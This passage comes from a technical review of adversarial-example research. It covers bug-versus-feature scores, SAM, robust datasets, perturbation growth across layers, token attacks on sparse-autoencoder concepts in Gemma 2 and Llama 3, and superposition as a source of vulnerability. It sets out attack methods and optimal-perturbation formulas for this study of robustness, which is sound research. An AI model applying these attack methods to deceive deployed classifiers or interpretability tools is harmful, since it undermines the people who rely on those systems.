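| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

For the standard network, bugs make up most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and at 1/255 it falls from 64.3% to 23.1% if only scores below 0.01 count. Crawford's group regards bugs and feature-based examples as the ends of a continuous range, so no cut-off is correct. They explain the decline at larger budgets by saying that a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than a change of features does, but once the budget allows both, the gradient leads mainly to features.

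These are shares of the adversarial examples that PGD finds, not of all those that exist. At 8/255, only 0.2% of ordinary attacks scored as bugs, yet Nakkiran's attack had found a non-transferring example for 98.6% of images (on a ResNet-18). Bugs therefore exist near almost every image for a standard network at that budget, but ordinary PGD rarely ends up at them. Similarly, the last column's larger share of bugs for adversarially trained networks at 8/255 need not mean that they have more bugs than standard ones. Their features are harder to change, and fewer attacks succeed. Their robust accuracy fell to 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255, where nearly all the successful attacks also moved the ensemble.

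### Sharpness-aware minimisation

When the group plotted the loss for the target class around single images, bugs sat in narrow pits, while feature-based examples lay in basins about as wide as those around clean images. This suggested a way to remove bugs without touching the features. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to have a low loss even when someone shifts its weights slightly:

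$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|<r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\Big].$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it applies the perturbation $\nu$, of size at most $r$, to the weights $\theta$ instead of the image. Yihao Zhang and colleagues observed that SAM gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy, and suggested that it makes networks learn more robust features.

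With SAM, accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of bugs among successful attacks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. Treating every error under attack as a successful attack gives a rough estimate that bugs fell from about 22% of all test images to 6%, while other successful attacks rose from 12% to 15%. On this estimate, the whole gain came from removing bugs. The effect was stronger on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where the share of bugs at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2% and accuracy under attack rose from 47.7% to 64.0%.

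Crawford's group tested whether the features themselves had become more robust by finding the smallest perturbation that fools a network when the attack follows the gradient of the *ensemble*. Following this gradient should lead the attack to shared features. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation was 0.38 for standard networks, 0.38 for SAM and 1.61 for adversarial training. This is good evidence against Zhang's suggestion, at least for these architectures and settings. It would also explain why SAM helps so little at larger budgets, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 1% with or without it.

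### The fragile features in robust datasets

The third column of the table bears on the weakness that Li's group had found in robust datasets. At 8/255, a network trained in the ordinary way on Crawford's robust dataset had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on this network scored below 0.10 and so counted as bugs. Most should have been bugs if Li's group were right that the data were clean and the remaining fault lay in the model. In the other attacks, the perturbation also affected other networks trained on the same dataset, which suggests that they had all learned the same fragile features. At 3/255, where the gap in robust accuracy is smaller, bugs made up 40.3% of successful attacks and may well account for part of the gap.

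The group then used the new network to build a second robust dataset, with the same matching procedure as the first. The new pictures looked like their starting images, as pictures built from a standard network do. If the network relied on robust features, the pictures should have looked like their labels.

Crawford and colleagues think this happens because robust features are partly made of fragile ones. A picture that contains the robust features of a dog also contains many faint patterns that go with dogs, and ordinary training can use those patterns separately, so a dataset can't determine which features a network learns from it. If they are right, the weak robustness that Li's group observed comes from a failure to isolate robust features in a dataset, and it is little evidence about whether a network that used only robust features would be safe. Their explanation would also weaken one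 of the 2019 arguments, that the robust dataset contains only the features a robust model uses.

### The assumption about random seeds

All of this depends on the assumption that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features from the data but have different bugs. Crawford's group cites earlier work in which convolutional networks had very similar class boundaries whatever their seed. Nakkiran tested the assumption more directly, with an attack designed to avoid fooling ten particular networks. The resulting pictures also failed to fool a network that had played no part in the attack 99.2% of the time under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Ten networks were evidently enough to represent others of their kind, and Crawford's four may do nearly as well.

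The results for ordinary PGD are less consistent. If attacks at 8/255 almost always changed features that every network shares, they should almost always transfer, but in Nakkiran's test a new network predicted the attacker's class only 52.1% of the time. Under the larger $\ell_2$ budget, the figure was 82.5%. Differences in architecture and in the number of attack steps may explain part of the discrepancy with Crawford's 0.2%, but the cut-off probably explains more. A pair no longer counts as a "bug" once the ensemble's response reaches a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes, which is much less than it takes to change a prediction. A score above 0.10 therefore shows that the perturbation affected the other networks, but not how much of its success against $f_0$ came from changing shared features.

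The assumption can fail when only some networks learn a real pattern, because the pattern will then look like a bug. If one network in five learns a certain texture, the chance that none of the four ensemble members does is $0.8^4$, or 41%, and even when one of them does, averaging cuts its response to a quarter. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is unreliable where performance varies a lot between training runs.

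Conversely, a fault that all the networks share will look like a feature of the data. The four ensemble members share $f_0$'s architecture, training images and training procedure. Networks that overfit the same mislabelled pictures, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares, might become fragile in the same places. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, could also produce shared faults if networks arrange their features in similar ways. Szegedy's group found early on that perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate portions of the data, so accidents of one sample cannot be the only cause. Perturbations also transfer across supervised architectures, so they are unlikely to depend entirely on one design. But Li's results show that they mostly fail to transfer between training methods, so an ensemble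 of supervised networks can at best identify what supervised networks have in common.

The learning test measures whether a new network can learn something true about clean images from a perturbation, so it doesn't rely on agreement between networks in the same way. Crawford's group applied it to ordinary attacks as a whole and to the non-transferring ones. They did not sort ordinary attacks by score and train on each group separately. Doing so would show whether examples in the middle of the range carry real patterns, and how much evidence a score of 0.10 provides.

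## How features change inside the network

A pixel change too faint to see grows through the layers of the network until it changes the predicted class. Neither the ensemble score nor the learning test tracks a single pair through the layers of the network that misclassifies it.

### How a small difference grows

Ilyas and colleagues compared the layers of VGG using the ratio of the distance within a pair to the typical distance between two different images. The same ratio can track how a perturbation changes from layer to layer. Suppose a perturbation is 2% as long as the typical distance between two images in pixels, and each layer multiplies the ratio by 1.5. The ratio is then 15% after five layers and 115% after ten, where the perturbed image is farther from the original than an unrelated photograph usually is. If each layer multiplied the ratio by only 1.2, it would be 12% after ten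 layers.

A layer with weight matrix $W$ can lengthen a difference by at most $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a network with $n$ layers, *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) multiplies these factors to get the bound

$$\frac{\|\delta_{\text{out}}\|}{\|\delta_{\text{in}}\|} \le \|W_n\|\,\|W_{n-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\|.$$

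The true growth can be much smaller than the bound, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, but every difference has its original length after both layers. An attacker looks for a direction that many layers stretch in turn, and random noise rarely lies along such a direction.

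Theoretical results on depth vary with their assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derives that a perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers after it. In its experiment on CIFAR-10, noise in a single layer of a trained network did more damage the closer that layer was to the input. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) considers small errors that enter at every layer. It finds that their combined effect in a plain network grows only with the square root of depth, so quadrupling the number of layers doubles it. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, the effect levels off if the corrections shrink suitably as the network gets deeper. An attacker would choose the direction of the errors, which this analysis does not consider, so the slower growth is little evidence that deep networks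 resist attacks.

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) measured each layer's sensitivity to perturbed inputs in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity rose layer by layer under PGD but peaked at the third layer under Gaussian noise. The paper attributes the rise to the ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero, and finds that convolutional layers counteract it. A ReLU can make a difference larger relative to the remaining activations, though it cannot lengthen the difference itself. For example, the vectors $(-5, 1)$ and $(-5, 2)$ differ by 1, about a fifth of the first vector's length. After the ReLU they become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, which still differ by 1, but the first vector's length is now also 1.

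The growth is also uneven. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared attacked images with harmlessly altered ones in 12 combinations of dataset and model. The attacked pairs exceeded the harmless range far more often, and their largest jump between consecutive layers often made up most of the total amplification. Ten equal factors are therefore a simplification. Multiplying the ratio by 20 in one layer and by about 1.12 in each of the other nine would give almost the same result.

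### Matching the representation of an unrelated image

An attack on the label only has to move the representation $h$ far enough along one direction, $w_k - w_j$. In ResNet-18, that leaves 511 perpendicular directions in which nothing needs to change. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the whole hidden representation instead. They took a source image $x_s$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and searched for

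$$\min_{x'} \|\phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\phi_l$ gives the activations of layer $l$. No label appears in this objective. To a person, the resulting picture still looked like the source, but its hidden representation closely resembled that of the guide, and looked typical of a natural image.

A changed label may mean only that the image has taken a small step across a nearby class boundary, leaving most of the layer's features as they were. A matched representation rules this out. If $\phi_l(x')$ and $\phi_l(x_g)$ were identical, every function of that layer would have the same value for both, so no readout trained on the layer could tell the perturbed image from the guide. Almost any feature that distinguishes source from guide at that layer would then be an adversarial feature. The control dataset of Ilyas and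 colleagues, which includes trucks labelled "frog", depends on the same weakness, although it was built without a perturbation budget.

The experiment shows that such pictures exist, but not that ordinary attacks produce them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the last convolutional layer's activations for pictures made to change the label with those for real images. Many of the altered pictures were unusually far from their original class, and the great majority were closer to the target class than the normalising distance. This suggests that label attacks also change much of the representation. But a large change in a few units can lower an average distance, so the individual units need to be examined too.

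### Fragments of visible patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many non-robust units detect small pieces of patterns that people also see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture predicts "dog" because it appears with the rest of the dog, but it is fragile because an attacker can add or remove it within the perturbation budget. The paper calls such features entangled with robust ones, and contrasts them with dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

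To test the idea, the researchers trained networks on random-class and fixed-class datasets so that they would rely on fragile features. They built test images by matching the representation of a robust model, so that only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the random-class network should score at chance on these images, and the fixed-class network should score below chance because the robust features in its training data indicated the wrong class.

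| Training data | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | ImageNet-9 (chance about 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random-class | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed-class | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover test sets built from robust models with $\ell_2$ training budgets from 1/16 to 1. On the stricter fixed-class test, the CIFAR-10 network scored only one to four points above chance. The result is much clearer on ImageNet-9, a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

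The test assumes that the matching procedure adds no fragile patterns, but Crawford and colleagues found such patterns in datasets made this way. These fragile patterns could be fragments of the visible ones, as the entanglement account predicts. But the scores would be the same if they only tended to appear alongside robust patterns during the optimisation, without being parts of anything visible. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two kinds of feature are linked than that the entanglement account explains the link.

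### Why slightly robust networks make better sources

Different standard networks could use different fragments of the same dog, in which case the larger patterns should be more widely shared than the fragments. A standard ResNet-50 scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 test images built from another standard network's representation, but 79.9% on images built from that of a slightly robust network trained with a budget of 1/16. When the source network's training budget was 1, the score was only 56.3%.

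Attacks on a slightly robust network should therefore transfer well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They attacked ResNet-50 networks trained with various $\ell_2$ budgets and tested the resulting images on other standard networks. They used 1,000 photographs, each with its own target class, and an attack budget of 16/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A transfer counted only if the second network predicted the target class.

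They also repeated the representation attack, matching 990 photographs to each of ten unrelated ones in the source network. They then measured the cosine similarity between the matched images' representations in the second network, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The columns give the source network's training budget, where 0 means standard training.

| Second network | Transfer, 0 | Transfer, 0.1 | Transfer, 1 | Cosine, 0 | Cosine, 0.1 | Cosine, 1 |
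|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 |

A little adversarial training of the source raised both measures for every network in the table. With a training budget of 5, the cosine for VGG-16 was back at 0.333. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks do not use many of the fragile features that standard networks depend on, so attacks on robust networks do not alter those features. Cosines are comparable only within a row. CLIP, for example, has a cosine of 0.529 in the first column, yet almost no attack from the standard source made it predict the target class.

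The researchers conclude that standard networks may share few features, and that ordinary transfer may depend on a handful of especially vulnerable ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that transfer comes from a large common stock of non-robust features. However, a representation attack makes any change that lowers the representation distance in the source network, and in a standard network those changes may exploit features specific to that network. Poor transfer would then show that the attack did not need the shared features, but they could still exist.

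### Sorting units by the noise they tolerate

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to sort the units of a network directly. An information bottleneck limits how much information about the input can pass through a layer while keeping what is needed for the prediction. Their version adds random noise to each unit of the last convolutional layer and adjusts the noise levels to minimise

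$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{1}{r_k} + \log r_k - 1\right).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for the correct label. In the second, $r_k$ is the variance of the noise at unit $k$ divided by the unit's natural variance. This term is smallest when the two variances are equal, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A unit counts as robust if its noise variance ends up above the largest natural variance of any unit, and as non-robust otherwise. The researchers then set one group of units to zero and ran the rest of the network on the other group.

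They applied this mainly to adversarially trained networks. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Units kept | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.73% | 44.71% |
| Robust | 99.87% | 99.38% |
| Non-robust | 34.82% | 20.64% |

Part of the network is suspiciously accurate on clean images, 20 points above the whole, probably because the correct label helps to choose the units. In a layer with ten units that each indicate one class, keeping only the unit for each image's correct class would give 100% accuracy whatever the image shows, and no attack on the image could lower it. The 99.38% is therefore not the accuracy of a robust classifier hidden in the network, since selecting the units requires already knowing the correct label.

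Kim and colleagues also sorted the units using attacked images. When PGD attacks on the same network succeeded, the non-robust units alone produced the network's wrong answer 93.43% of the time. This result has a similar problem, because putting the units that support the correct label in one group tends to leave the units that support the wrong label in the other.

For their last experiment, which doesn't depend on reading accuracy from selected units, they designed an attack that also increases the loss gradient at the non-robust units. It lowered the VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 44.7% under PGD. Increasing the gradient at the units labelled robust was less effective but still lowered accuracy to 35.9%.

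### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Units may be the wrong pieces to sort if one unit takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder learns a longer list of features from the activations. It converts the vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ is that direction's strength in the current input. Researchers label a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most and call the result a concept.

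*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, first titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the concepts that sparse autoencoders find in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The attack uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, tests them, and keeps the one that changes the active concepts most. Changing one token could nearly double the overlap between a text's active concepts and those of an unrelated text. Attacks on single concepts succeeded for over 60% of those selected, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a concept off. Attempts to switch on the least active concepts failed, probably because many entries in an autoencoder's dictionary of concepts never activate for any input.

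Replacing a word with a synonym left only 66 to 73% of the original concepts among the most active, even when no attacker chose the word. But the synonyms never switched off the few strongly active concepts that the researchers tracked, so the losses must have been mostly among weaker ones.

In later layers, the original concepts were easier to disrupt, but a chosen set of new ones was harder to produce. The paper suggests that both effects come from the language model, because small changes in the input can grow as they pass through it, while its later representations are too abstract and spread out for one token to steer precisely.

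### A change in the network or in the dictionary

The 2025 researchers concluded that their attacks left the language model's representations largely intact. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations, to detect whether a text was harmful, about business, positive in tone, or about the arts. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less.

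This is good evidence that the broad topic was preserved, but much weaker evidence about the other properties, because a dictionary with 131,000 entries covers far finer distinctions than four probes do. The input has also changed. A network given a new word should represent something new, so a dictionary that registers the change may be working correctly.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. It studies TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and the scores are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If a paraphrase lowers the second score to 2.99, the third feature replaces the second, although the network's activations have hardly changed.

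In the language model GPT-2, 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the text, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. The researchers then varied $k$ and dictionary size separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered a rare feature's chance of surviving a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size made almost no difference. The larger $k$ also made the reconstruction more accurate, so the usual measure of quality improved as the rare features became less reliable.

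The language model was the same throughout, so the dictionary must be responsible for that decline. Huang and colleagues reversed some of it by training the autoencoder to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in its paraphrase. The survival of rare features rose by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with similar reconstruction. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues also blame the training objective in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). They randomly replaced tokens during training to break up common combinations, which made the features more reliable on unfamiliar data, but they did not test the features against attacks.

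A concept in a dictionary should change when the property it stands for changes, so a stable dictionary is not necessarily a good one. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this for the image networks CLIP and DINOv2 by altering chosen attributes. Larger dictionaries sometimes tracked these changes less well.

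Using one fixed dictionary for both inputs also keeps differences between autoencoder training runs from confusing the comparison. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) does this when it compares a language model with a compressed copy. The cutoff is still a problem, so it helps to compare the scores before $\phi$ discards any, to see whether a feature lost much of its strength or only its rank.

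There is some direct evidence that invisible changes to images also change features inside the network. Most of the attacks on CLIP described earlier still worked when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced a layer's activations. The reconstruction contains only what the autoencoder's features represent, so changes in some of those features must have caused the later layers' wrong answers. Not all of the changed features necessarily matter, but researchers could find those that do by restoring features to their original values, a few at a time, and checking when the correct prediction returns.

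## How overlapping feature directions make a network vulnerable

Restoring features a few at a time could show which changes caused a wrong answer, but not why a change too faint to see can alter so many features at once. One proposed reason is that networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap, so the measured value of one feature depends partly on the others. An attacker can therefore change many features slightly to shift the one they are targeting.

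### Superposition and interference

Take a layer whose activation vector is the sum introduced earlier, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and suppose that every direction $v_i$ has length one. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$. If all the directions were perpendicular, the overlaps would be zero and the reading would be exact, but a layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. Researchers call the representation of more features than dimensions *superposition*. The definition Stevinson and colleagues use also requires that some decoder can approximately recover each feature, since otherwise the layer would have lost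 information.

Superposition is workable for two reasons. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the overlaps can be small. Features are also usually sparse, meaning most are absent from any one input, so most terms of the sum are zero.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to examine completely. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer hidden units and then reconstructs the list:

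$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

With five features and two hidden units, a network trained on dense data represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

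When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, each overlaps its two neighbours by 0.31 and the other two by −0.81. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, the absent features read these amounts instead of zero. As long as only one feature is active at a time, the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and a bias of −0.31 would cancel the positive ones, though it would also reduce the true reading to 0.69. But if both neighbours of an absent feature have the value 1, the absent feature reads 0.62 before the bias and 0.31 after it, so the network registers it as present. If features are independent and each is present 10% of the time, both neighbours are active in only 1% of inputs, but an attacker can produce this combination whenever it is useful.

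### Why the norm matters

Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an attacker can directly change each feature's activation by up to 0.05 (an $\ell_\infty$ budget). Changing the target itself moves its reading by 0.05. Changing the other 100, with signs chosen so that their effects add, moves it by another $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. The total is 0.55, eleven times what the attacker could achieve without overlap. If the signs of the changes were random, the reading would typically move by only 0.07.

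If the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for all the features together, the best perturbation without overlap changes only the target and moves the reading by 0.5. With overlap, the best perturbation changes the target by 0.354 and each of the other 100 features by 0.0354. This moves the reading by 0.71, with half of the change coming from the target and half from the other features combined.

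The difference comes from the dual norm in Goh's formula for linear features. If $g = (1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$ lists the target's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, the attacker can move the target by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$, so $\|g\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute overlaps, which is 11 here. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the combined change across features, and $\|g\|_*$ is then the length of $g$, which is $\sqrt{2}$. With 10,000 overlapping features instead of 100, the norms would be 1,001 and about 10.

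A short calculation gives the least amount of overlap possible. For $M$ directions of length one in $d$ dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{M}{d},$$

because the matrix of overlaps has a trace of $M$ and at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues. The left-hand side is the average squared length of $g$, so an $\ell_2$ attacker typically gains a factor of at least $\sqrt{M/d}$. ResNet-18's 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions would give a factor of about 1.4 if they all had the same length. That is a modest gain. A large one under an $\ell_2$ budget needs overlaps well above this minimum, many more features per dimension, or a build-up over several layers.

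In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis propose that interference builds up across layers. Features falsely activated in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can use interference again. Amplification by a factor of 1.4 in each of ten layers would multiply to about 29, if each layer amplifies the same changes as the layer before it.

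All these figures assume the attacker can set each activation independently. In practice, the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, and those changes can move the features only in certain combinations. The arithmetic therefore shows how overlap can help an attacker, but not how much it helps against a real network.

### The first toy-model results

In a toy network without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first output are $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers, and each gives an attacker another way to change that output. Elhage and colleagues note that unlimited training data might not remove these weights, since superposition is the best solution for sparse data.

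They measured the effect with $\ell_2$ attacks of up to 10% of the average length of an input. Gradient-based attacks worked badly when features were extremely sparse, because the ReLU outputs were zero about 99% of the time and the gradient there is also zero. So they calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it.

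Vulnerability also closely followed the number of features per dimension, which the group estimated as $\|W\|_F^2/m$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. The sum approximately counts the represented features because each one's weight vector has a length of about one. Vulnerability and features per dimension may rise together because, by the lower bound above, the squared change in a reading grows at least in proportion to $M/d$. The bound doesn't exactly match what the group measured, which was the damage to the network's performance, because that also depends on the ReLU.

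The researchers also attacked the networks during training to see whether superposition would decrease. It did, but removing it completely required attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector. They were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. If it contributes a lot, they would expect robust networks to be easier to interpret but less accurate, because such networks represent fewer features. They would also expect attacks to transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly.

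### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments to networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, ranging from data where every feature was present in every input to data where each was present a tenth of the time. They attacked the networks by adding a little noise to each input and taking one gradient step, again with an $\ell_2$ limit of 10% of the input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. When they used the 2022 group's analytic attack instead, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

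Sparsity affects the test data as well as the network, which could distort the comparison. The researchers argue that this distortion would make them understate their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so give an attack fewer routes to the output.

To test the other direction, Gorton and Lewis trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one, although the features' general arrangement was often very similar. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some patterns of overlap are more vulnerable than others, which a single number for the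 whole network can't measure.

They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so in ResNet-18 they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the output of each of the four main stages in ImageNet networks trained against attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active dictionary features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

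The researchers interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder that can use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time has to leave more out when the network represents more. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also points out that nobody has tested the confounds of this measure.

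### A measurement that points the other way

Another measurement gave a different result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but looked at how evenly the dictionary's features share the total activation. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

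Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the group's measure of superposition, which exceeds 1 when the layer has more effective features than neurons.

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of effective features, as it should if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing pictures), it raised the number, up to doubling it. With ten classes, it usually lowered the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. Cutting the network to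 a quarter of its width eliminated the increase in the deep layers.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while a network without it has to give some up. But their feature count also rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, and it depends on how the autoencoder was trained, so they recommend using it only for comparisons. The two ResNet-18 studies used different datasets and measures, and neither directly measured the overlap between feature directions. Until someone applies both measures to the same networks, the ResNet-18 evidence that robustness reduces superposition is weak.

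### The best attack on a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate both the overlaps and the true label after any perturbation. The input has $k$ blocks, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ numbers, and a linear readout with one weight vector $w_c$ per class produces the class scores. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions can't all be perpendicular. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction but not the true class.

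Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, and so changes the difference between the two scores by

$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\delta = \delta \cdot W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, $\delta$ has a limited length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its product with a fixed vector is largest when the two are parallel, so the best perturbation is

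$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\|_2}.$$

Each input changes in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with $w_k - w_j$, even if that input is evidence for a third class. For example, let class 1 point along $(1, 0)$ and class 2 along $(0, 1)$, with the encoder and the readout using the same directions. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises the evidence for class 2 by equal amounts. If class 3 points along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the evidence for it stays the same. If it points along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the evidence for it falls 1.4 times as much as the evidence for class 1. The best attacks on these two networks differ, even though both networks represent three classes in two dimensions.

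Shi and colleagues compared the formula with $\ell_2$ attacks found by PGD. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions. This match is limited evidence for superposition, because in a linear network $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$ is the gradient of the score difference, so an attack that follows gradients should find it whether or not the classes overlap. They also say that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

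Experiments that varied the overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension rises.

| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
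| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The difficulty of choosing among more classes can't be the main reason robust accuracy falls, because it was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. The ideal control would remove only the overlap and keep the same classes and width, but this is impossible because the directions wouldn't fit in that width without overlapping.

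### Why attacks would transfer

The same formula gives an account of transfer. If a second network's encoder and readout are rotated copies of the first's, $QW_e$ and $Qw_c$, the rotation cancels:

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The two networks then have the same best attack, although their hidden units may look nothing alike. This leaves open why separately trained networks would arrive at the same arrangement.

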